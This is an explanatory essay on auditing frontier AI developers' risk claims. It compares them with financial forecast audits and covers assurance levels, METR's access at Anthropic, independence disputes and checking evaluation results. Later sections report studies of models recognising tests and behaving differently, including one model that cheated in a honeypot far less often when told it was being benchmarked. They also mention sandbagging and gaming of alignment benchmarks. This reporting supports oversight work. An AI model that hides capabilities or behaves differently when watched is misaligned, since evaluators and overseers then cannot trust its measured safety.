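Suppose Pell, the stablecoin issuer with a $30 million hole in its reserves, forecasts $4 million of interest next year. It assumes that it will have $100 million in the bank at 4 percent. If the auditor finds no problem, her report will cover three things:

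- **The assumptions.** Nothing has come to her attention to make her believe that they are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. This is normally a limited-assurance conclusion, because evidence about the future is speculative, although the standard allows a positive one if she is satisfied.
- **The preparation.** In her opinion, Pell has prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions and presented it according to the accounting rules.
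- **The outcome.** She gives no assurance that Pell will earn $4 million. She warns that actual results are likely to differ, perhaps materially.

A careful auditor would not give Pell this report. She has to compare the assumptions with past results, and last year Pell earned only $2.8 million because it usually had $70 million in the bank. If a significant assumption has no reasonable basis, she must give an adverse opinion or withdraw, even if the arithmetic is correct.

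National standards take a similar approach. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditors, permits only limited assurance on a forecast's assumptions, but reasonable assurance on how the company prepared the forecast from them. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AT Section 301* says that only the company can take responsibility for its assumptions, so a practitioner's report must not suggest that the practitioner prepared the forecast.

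The same division is useful for a claim about AI risk. In its August risk report, Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) on eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. An outsider could look for evidence against each claim and then judge separately whether the conclusion follows. The outsider's report could warn readers that it does not guarantee what will happen in the future.

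But there are three important differences between a financial forecast and a claim about AI risk.

An auditor can compare last year's forecast with last year's results, but this is not useful for rare catastrophes. A year without a catastrophe is 99 percent likely if the yearly risk is 1 percent and 90 percent likely if the risk is 10 percent, so one such year hardly helps an auditor tell the two risks apart.

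Second, Pell's forecast follows from its assumptions by multiplication, so an auditor can give a positive opinion on that step. No formula leads from eight claims about a model to "low" risk. Experts could accept every claim and still disagree about the conclusion, so the step from assumptions to conclusion, which is the strongest part of a forecast report, may be one of the weaker parts of a report on AI risk.

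Third, many of the assumptions in a risk assessment are inability and disposition claims about the current model. Pell can ask its bank how much money it has, but an AI developer may not know whether its model has hidden capabilities. An outsider who reports that "nothing has come to our attention" may have had no method for finding them.

These differences limit how much confidence a forecast-style report could give, but separating the assumptions from the outcome is still better than giving a single opinion that "the model is safe". ISAE 3400 also limits the forecast period to the time for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions, and this rule carries over well. For a new product, the period could be short and divided into weeks or months.

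For AI models, the whole period may have to be very short. On July 24, 2026, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, relying partly on its having assessed Fable 5 the same way. On September 1, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. If a report on the July assessment had listed the absence of such incidents as an assumption, it would have lapsed under that rule.

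## Setting the level, access and independence of an AI audit

An outside assessor who sees only a developer's public product, or who needs the developer's permission to publish, will usually produce a weaker report than one without those limits, even if both check the same claim. The developer and the assessor agree on access and publication rights before the work starts. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share private information with outside assessors typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

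### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check the safety and security claims of frontier developers, whose AI systems are at most a year behind the best. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence such an audit gives.

| Level | How the auditors work | What could still escape them | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
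| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and report mainly on one system | False or selective information, and risks elsewhere in the company | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Careful concealment | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | They take still less on trust and cover the company's systems, processes and risks more fully | A determined, well-organized deception | Not yet feasible |
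| AAL-4 | They verify enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Dangers that the company doesn't know about either | Not yet feasible |

The third column is an inference from how the levels differ. Its last entry matters because even AAL-4 mainly protects readers against a company that lies, not against hidden abilities that an honest developer has missed.

Higher levels take longer and cost more because the auditors check more for themselves. Some current engagements are very small. METR's *Updates*, the evaluation group's list of its publications, describes two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents, with one tester at Anthropic and two at OpenAI.

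Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. A buyer can also choose a level based on the decision it has to make. AAL-1 would probably be enough for a hospital that wants a model to draft appointment letters. A government that relies on a developer's promise to keep a dangerous model inside the company needs a higher level, because the developer has more reason to hide a failure and the public can't see whether one has occurred.

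### How the levels compare with accountants' assurance

The four levels of the AAL scale combine the amount of access, the breadth of the audit and how little the auditors take on trust. They do not correspond to limited and reasonable assurance, for which accountants start with a defined claim and then decide how much work to do on it.

Suppose Larch, an imaginary AI developer, claims that its model scored 81 percent on a coding test. An auditor who sees the complete logs and reruns the test could give reasonable assurance on that score, even though she has examined only one system. Another auditor could spend months inside Larch on an AAL-2 audit and still be unable to give an opinion on whether its overall risk is acceptable, because there are no agreed criteria. Anyone commissioning an audit therefore has to specify both the level of the audit and the form of conclusion they want on each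 claim.

Reasonable assurance also falls short of AAL-4. An AAL-4 auditor would need a way to detect forgeries like the confirmations that EY accepted at Wirecard.

The word "audit" also causes confusion. An audit of financial statements always aims for reasonable assurance, but Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open how much effort an AI audit takes. An AAL-1 audit that relies on the developer's own statements may be closer to an accountant's review, or to agreed-upon procedures, and many accountants would not call it an audit.

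In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that work as informal pilots and research collaborations, with too little access and no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR now calls many of its reports "reviews", using the word in its ordinary sense rather than the accounting one.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

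An auditor can test something correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion by treating a partial or simplified object of study as enough to judge the risk from the whole system or company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". In their account, risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance acting together.

Suppose Larch's auditor tests its model and finds nothing alarming. She could go wrong in at least four ways:

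- **Model and product.** She tests the model in a plain chat window. Larch's customers give it a web browser and their passwords, and run fifty copies at once.
- **Product and company.** She tests what Larch sells. Its engineers use a stronger model without filters, and that model can change the company's own code.
- **Software and hardware.** The filters block every harmful request she tries. But a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a badly guarded server and run it without any filters.
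- **Rule and practice.** Larch's written policy allows its head of safety to stop a release. The minutes show that she learned about the last two releases from the press announcements.

All of her test results could be accurate. Prager Metis made a similar mistake when it audited FTX without understanding what a sister company was doing with customers' money.

Hiring several specialists does not solve this by itself. One might test the model's knowledge of biology, another its behaviour and a third the security of the servers, while nobody checks whether a thief could combine weaknesses in different areas. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits will be narrow but want them to cover everything together. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for comparing the reports and finding the gaps.

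### Terms to settle before the work starts

Larch and its auditor should first write down which claims, models, dates and risks the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An audit that covers only misuse can be good, but its title should not suggest that it covers more.

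Next comes access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Send requests as a customer would | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter |
| The model without filters, plus its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) | Separate what the model can't do from what a filter blocks | Whether further training would bring out an ability |
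| The weights | Train the model further and study its internal activity | How the company uses the model |
| Documents and interviews arranged by the company | Compare claims with the company's records | What the company left out |
| Employee-like access | Search the records and question staff directly | What staff keep off the systems or behind tighter permissions |

An auditor may have one kind of access without another, such as permission to read internal messages but not touch the weights, or the reverse, so the contract should list each kind separately. Larch should also provide enough computing time and technical help, because access to the weights is of little use to an auditor who can't run the model.

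The auditor must also protect the secrets she is given, because competitors and criminals want them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The agreement should not prevent the auditor from publishing her conclusion.

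The choice of tests can decide the result of an audit. Suppose Larch has run 20 safety tests, of which 16 came out well and 4 badly. If Larch chooses five to show the auditor, all five can be good. If the auditor picks five at random, the chance that all are good is about 28 percent, and with ten it is about 4 percent. Even then, the auditor can pick only from tests that Larch thought of. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and to be able to adjust the audit's scope when they find something unexpected.

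Payment is harder to get right. A developer that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. To reduce the pressure this puts on auditors, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. If Larch does pay, it should at least owe the same fee whatever the auditor concludes, and it should not be able to end the contract because it dislikes a draft.

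Developers may also want some control over the report. Letting Larch point out factual errors is fair and makes the report more accurate. Letting it redact trade secrets or instructions for building weapons is often reasonable. A right to block publication is much worse, because readers will see only the reports that Larch likes and won't know how many others there were. A right to delay publication can have nearly the same effect if it has no time limit.

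Larch could fairly ask to redact some evidence, but the auditor should be allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether her conclusion depends on the redacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the unredacted version. A contract could also name a third party to settle disputes over what is confidential.

Finally, the contract should state when the conclusion lapses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest periodically examining slow-changing things such as governance in depth, automatically monitoring things that change constantly, and conducting a new review after a release or a serious incident. For Larch, the conclusion might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the company releases a new model, loosens a filter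 or has a security breach.

Groups that evaluate AI systems have begun to standardize such terms. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared standard makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse bad terms, but METR's staff contributed to this one, so evaluators are helping to set the rules for their own work.

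### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's access to AI companies' information and models has grown quickly. For METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews, according to METR. A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on risks from the AI agents they use internally. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

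Anthropic went further in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This reduces a weakness of the 2025 review, in which Anthropic chose which documents to hand over.

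METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can still require extensive redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

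Under the risk assessment approach it set out in October 2026, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. These terms are much better than those METR had for its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. Readers of the November assessment still have to take a good deal on trust, especially since METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

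Readers of a financial audit don't see the auditor's working papers. But they know which standards the auditor followed, and if the company is listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can inspect them. METR's readers don't have either protection yet. Until they do, METR should show as much of its evidence as possible, and a regulator or second evaluator should be able to read the rest.

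The redactions also vary between reports. In the pilot with four companies, METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the November assessment, describes all the redactions that mattered. A reader should look for such a statement in each report instead of judging METR's work by the general terms.

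That review also shows that an audit's conclusions can be months old when they are published. Its headline finding about catastrophic risk concerned Anthropic's models as of July 15, and METR published it on November 5, 113 days later. By then METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The arrangement gives METR enough access for AAL-2. Its staff can look things up instead of relying on what Anthropic tells them, and they study the company as well as its models. But a level applies to a particular audit, and METR's published work mainly covers AI systems that act against their developers' wishes and AI that speeds up AI research. An AAL-2 audit of the company would also have to consider misuse, information security and governance. Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which may fill some of these gaps. METR's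 reports seem to reach the depth of AAL-2 on single subjects, but not yet for the company as a whole.

Giving six people staff accounts falls far short of AAL-4. They could easily miss a conversation that managers kept off Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic controls the accounts.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this kind of access in September 2026 and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No."

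Gyges objects mainly to the personal ties between METR's staff and people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR's staff would often have to do the same under that standard.

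METR's public policies address only part of this. METR says on its website that it will reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure warns readers about a conflict but doesn't remove it. For each assessment, METR could assign people without close ties and publish how it chose them. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be fairly cheap and would help settle the argument.

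The objection about money is weaker. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It does accept free tokens, the units of text in which developers charge for using their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. Whether they are depends on how METR uses them. Tokens for testing Anthropic's model are part of the access, much as a company doesn't charge an auditor for entering its warehouse. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and it could lose that benefit if it fell out with the companies that provide them. It could deal with this by paying for those uses and publishing the value of the tokens it still gets free.

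Gyges also traces funding through other organizations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. One of its former chief executives now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR split off, and later a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant that money for METR, but admits having no proof.

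METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and lists a wide range of donors, so it probably doesn't depend on any single grant. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR seems to meet both criteria, but they don't cover donors who own shares in Anthropic. Readers would learn more from a list of METR's largest donors and their holdings in AI companies.

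Gyges doubted that METR had even a handful of relevant staff. A month later, METR had six people at Anthropic. Six is very few for a company with thousands of employees, but auditors always work with samples, and one METR tester found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. A small team can therefore find real problems, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that none exist.

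The most important objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei's comparison with banking greatly overstates METR's power, because a bank can't expel its supervisor and the supervisor can order it to change, while METR can only publish. Anthropic would suffer some damage to its reputation if it threw METR out, but METR's staff may still be cautious for fear of losing their access. Financial auditing has a partial remedy. A company listed in the United States must publicly report a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. Anthropic and METR could agree to a notice period and a public explanation from each side if the access ends.

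A legal mandate does not guarantee that an auditor will find problems either. EY was Wirecard's official auditor and had far more staff than METR, yet it missed the fraud for years. Access, skill and willingness to report bad news each matter separately. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

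Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in her own name, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Her argument doesn't resolve Gyges's complaint about independence, but it is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator. Anthropic's heavy redactions in November are also more harmful in this situation, because other researchers can't learn from evidence they never see.

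### What professional auditors would ask for

Gyges thinks Anthropic should have signed a legal agreement with "a real auditor". An accounting firm would be bound by firmer rules on independence. It would also insist on the preconditions in ISAE 3000, such as suitable criteria, which many AI developers could not yet meet, and it would want management to accept responsibility for the claim. If the client restricted the work so much that the firm expected to disclaim a conclusion, the firm would normally have to refuse the engagement.

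Under that rule, the practitioner's access to evidence matters more than readers' access. Anthropic's November redactions would not necessarily break the rule, because METR had seen the evidence. Larch would break it by asking for an opinion on how it trained a model while denying the auditor access to the training records.

These conditions protect readers, but they also protect the firm from blame for things it could not see. Accounting firms also have a commercial interest, because they earn more if customers and governments demand more assurance.

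The same caution applies to *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Brundage and colleagues set out the four levels. The people who helped write it, though not on behalf of their employers, include staff from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI, which would create business for several of these organizations. But it also recommends public assessments of the quality of auditors' work and an accreditation scheme that can hold auditors accountable, and careless auditors could lose customers as a result.

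## Checking a reported evaluation result

Suppose Larch, the imaginary AI developer, publishes two results for its new model. The model correctly answered 62 percent of 500 questions on a laboratory troubleshooting test, just under the 65 percent at which Larch has promised extra safeguards. It also failed all 100 attempts at a dangerous task. An auditor with the logs can confirm that Larch recorded those numbers.

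Before relying on the reported results, a reader also needs to know whether Larch tested the model it deploys, whether someone else would get the same score, and how much of the score could be chance. The reader then needs to know how hard the testers tried, whether the model had seen the questions or recognized the test, and whether the test measures what Larch wants to claim. It makes sense to check in this order because there is little point in calculating the error on a different model's score.

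### Whether Larch tested the model it deploys

One product name can cover several models. According to *AgentProv* (2026), companies that sell access to a model may silently replace it with another, wrap it in extra software, or quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run). Detecting these changes from the model's answers is unreliable, because a provider's hidden instructions can change the text so much that a test wrongly indicates that an honest provider has swapped the model.

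Developers sometimes vary a model's behaviour on purpose. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that, according to Anthropic's June system card for Fable, the model would silently perform worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models, a use that broke the terms of service. An evaluator whose test set off that classifier would have measured the degraded version.

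It also matters when a system was tested. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation group, wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But it is right that a test of the released version is weak evidence about earlier versions that staff were already using.

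The easiest evidence for Larch to provide is an ordinary record of the hash of the weights it tested, their precision, and any hidden instructions and filters. An auditor with employee-like access can then compare this record with what is running on Larch's servers. An evaluator without that access needs Larch to prove the match, using special hardware or cryptography.

### Using hardware to prove which model took the test

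Remote attestation, the signed record of which program a machine has loaded, can also cover a model and its test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system around a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
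2. The sealed environment starts, and its chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Larch and the auditor compare that hash with the published software.
3. Larch uploads its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither sees the other's material.
4. The environment runs the test. It then signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
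5. Later, a customer sends a prompt to a model running in a similar environment. The reply comes with a signed statement that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

The prototype ran a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's hardware. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a graphics chip. If each of Larch's 500 questions used 1,024 tokens, the test would take more than three days. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in support for sealed environments to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times that of an ordinary run.

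Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, and there are several published attacks on this kind of hardware. The prototype also used a 4-bit version of the model because the full one needed too much memory. The system can sign a statement that the 4-bit version came from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat a test of the 4-bit version as a valid approximation. But on one test the 4-bit version scored 51.4 percent, while a 16-bit version scored 58.9 percent. Larch is only three points below its threshold, so it would need to test the version it serves.

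### Using cryptography to prove it

Zero-knowledge proofs can do a similar job without special hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for evaluations of arbitrary models. Larch would publish *H*(*W*), the hash of its secret weights *W*. For each question *x*, it would publish the answer *y* and a proof that a model with those weights gives *y* for *x*. Anyone could check the 500 proofs, confirm that they all use the same hash, and add up the score. A further proof can cover the scoring, so that Larch reveals only the total, but then somebody has to audit the scoring code.

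These proofs establish that weights with that score exist, but not that Larch's customers are using them, so Larch would also have to prove that its later replies came from those weights. Proving every reply takes a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge a few at random. If Larch used a cheaper model for 2 percent of replies, 100 random challenges would have an 87 percent chance of catching at least one, provided Larch couldn't predict which replies users would challenge.

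South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for much larger ones. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. Outside evaluators could use this to confirm that customers get the same model the evaluators tested. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that evaluators otherwise have no way to confirm this.

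Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. One graphics chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

| Step | Per request of 1,024 tokens | For Larch's 500 questions |
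|---|---|---|
| Making the proofs, on one chip | about 9 seconds | about 78 minutes |
| Storing them | 18.78 MB | about 9.4 GB |
| Checking them, on an ordinary processor | about 17 seconds | about 2.4 hours |

The last column is an estimate that assumes 1,024 tokens per question and a model of Maverick's size. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, once per model. Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, which is practical for a 500-question test but not for every customer request.

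FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). That is enough for many exam questions but far too little for tests in which a model works on a software project for hours, and those tests matter most for claims about AI agents.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The comparison is worth doing because several crypto exchanges got their proofs of solvency wrong when they turned a design into code.

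### What Larch could still hide behind a valid proof

A proof of reserves can be correct while the exchange is insolvent, and a proof of an evaluation can likewise be correct but misleading. It shows only that certain weights gave certain answers to certain questions. Larch could run the test with ten different prompts and prove only the lowest score. It could pick an easy test, or one that has little to do with the danger. If it wanted a high score, it could train the model on the 500 questions first and then correctly prove that the model answers them well.

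Proofs are most useful against substitution. As Schnabl and colleagues point out, they also prevent honest mix-ups, such as attaching one model's results to another. Anthropic had to correct such a mix-up in its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a proof can't make up for a badly chosen test, and readers who see "proved" next to a score may think somebody has also checked the choice of test.

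### Whether someone else would get the same score

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the questions, the exact prompts, the settings and the scoring rules. Small changes in these can affect the score more than switching from one model to another. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and compared their results with the model's published score.

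| Version and method | Score |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, no worked examples in the prompt, unreadable answers counted as wrong | 51.4% |
| The same run, leaving out unreadable answers | 57.4% |
| 16-bit weights, a different context size, no worked examples | 58.9% |
| Published score, with five worked examples in the prompt | 66.7% |

All four figures could appear in a report as "Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU". The first two come from the same answers and differ only because the scoring program couldn't read about 50 of them. Two more runs of the 4-bit version, on other machine setups, scored 52.6 and 48.6 percent. Schnabl and colleagues attribute those differences to randomness in how a model picks its words.

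A second tester who gets 59 percent has not shown that Larch's 62 percent was wrong. Getting exactly 62 with Larch's own code would not show that it was right either, because a mistake in the answer key would produce the same error twice. A better check is to rerun the test with Larch's code, then have someone who hasn't seen the scores mark 50 randomly chosen answers.

Exact reproduction is possible in principle. If the tester records the random numbers used to pick words, the main remaining differences come from how chips round their calculations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding, so an inspector could rerun a prompt and expect an identical result. The inspector would need the model's weights and enough computing power. Most customers have neither, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight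 Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is infeasible for them to rerun a large model themselves.

### How much of the score could be chance

Larch's 500 questions are a sample of all the similar questions it could have included. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 62 percent on 500 questions, that is √(0.62 × 0.38/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 58 to 66 percent.

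Larch's threshold of 65 percent lies inside that interval, so the test can't show with much confidence that the model is below it. Narrowing the interval to 2 percentage points either way would take about 2,260 questions in total. Larch could also treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, which would take less work than writing 1,760 new questions.

The formula applies only if each question is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the test has 50 passages with ten questions on each, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers on the same passage, the interval grows to about 7 points either way.

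Comparing two models requires the results for each question, because the same two overall scores can be weak or strong evidence that one model is better. Larch's previous model, for example, might have scored 59 percent on the same test, with 15 fewer correct answers than the new one. If the new model got 55 questions right that the old one missed, and missed 40 that the old one got right, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15 percent of the time. If it gained 20 and lost 5, they would do so less than 1 percent of the time.

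The same formula is useless for Larch's other result, the 100 failures, because with *p* at zero it gives an error of zero. Instead, find the highest true success rate that would still produce 100 failures in a row at least 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3 percent. (A handy approximation for *n* failures is 3 divided by *n*.)

Here too, the trials have to be independent. If Larch's testers wrote ten prompts and ran each ten times, and each prompt got nearly the same answer every time, they have something closer to ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26 percent. Even with independent trials, the 3 percent bound applies only to the model version, kind of prompt, tools, time limit and filters used in the test.

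### Whether the testers tried hard enough

When a developer benefits from a low score, a reader should ask what could have raised it. Llama's published MMLU score was nearly 8 points higher than its 16-bit score without worked examples, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute that gap to the prompt. A gain of that size would take Larch's model from 62 to about 70 percent, well past its threshold.

To judge the effort, a reader needs to know:

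- whether the testers had a version without filters or refusals
- which tools the model could use, and whether anyone had checked that they worked
- how many attempts it got at each task, and how much text it could write before the test cut it off
- whether the testers trained it further for the task
- whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

The number of attempts alone can change the result substantially. A model that solves a task in 10 percent of attempts scores 10 percent with one try, but 65 percent with ten independent tries if one success is enough. The 65 percent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, as someone breaking into a computer usually can.

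Larch could publish its score at several budgets, say 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens per question. If the score levels off as the budget grows, that is some evidence that the testers elicited most of what the model can do with those tools, though the model could also be underperforming deliberately. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

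### Whether the model had seen the questions

Questions and answers from public tests often end up in developers' training data. Suppose Larch's model gets 58 percent of questions right when it hasn't memorized the answers, but has memorized the answers to 50 of the test's 500 questions. It would score about 62 percent. This error is about as large as the sampling error, but a longer test with the same share of memorized questions would not reduce it.

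The best check is a new set of equally difficult questions, written after Larch collected its training data. If the model scores 62 percent on the old questions and 58 on the new ones, memorization is a likely reason, though with 500 questions in each set, a gap of 4 points could also be chance. Keeping the questions secret helps, and the sealed environment in *Attestable Audits* hides them from the developer. Questions that an evaluator sends to the ordinary public product are no longer secret, since the developer may record every prompt.

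A memorized test makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error would be on the safe side for Larch's claim that the model falls below a danger threshold. But memorizing a test of good behaviour can make a model look safer than it is. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it reports. A developer can cause this without copying any test questions, by training on many situations that resemble the test.

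### Whether the model recognized the test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this noticing evaluation awareness, and there is now good evidence that it is common. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

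cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair. The 43 percent doesn't mean that 43 percent of the results are wrong, and without the size and direction of the effect, readers can't correct for it.

A small experiment measured one such effect on Fable 5.2, the same model with tighter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when a line added at the start of the prompt explained that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and the chart covers one environment, with a line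 chosen because it seemed most likely to show an effect. Although peralice calls the results very tentative, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an AI agent runs into a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared six models' decisions in these tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

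Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the test was for changed the rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved it in opposite directions. A model that believes someone is testing its persistence might, for example, push past a warning that it would heed in ordinary use.

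The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. The extra line in peralice's experiment identified the task as a test of how agents behave, which nearly revealed its purpose, and the model then cheated less. Both results may have depended on what the model inferred the tester wanted. If so, no fixed correction will work, because awareness of being tested can raise a score in one test and lower it in another.

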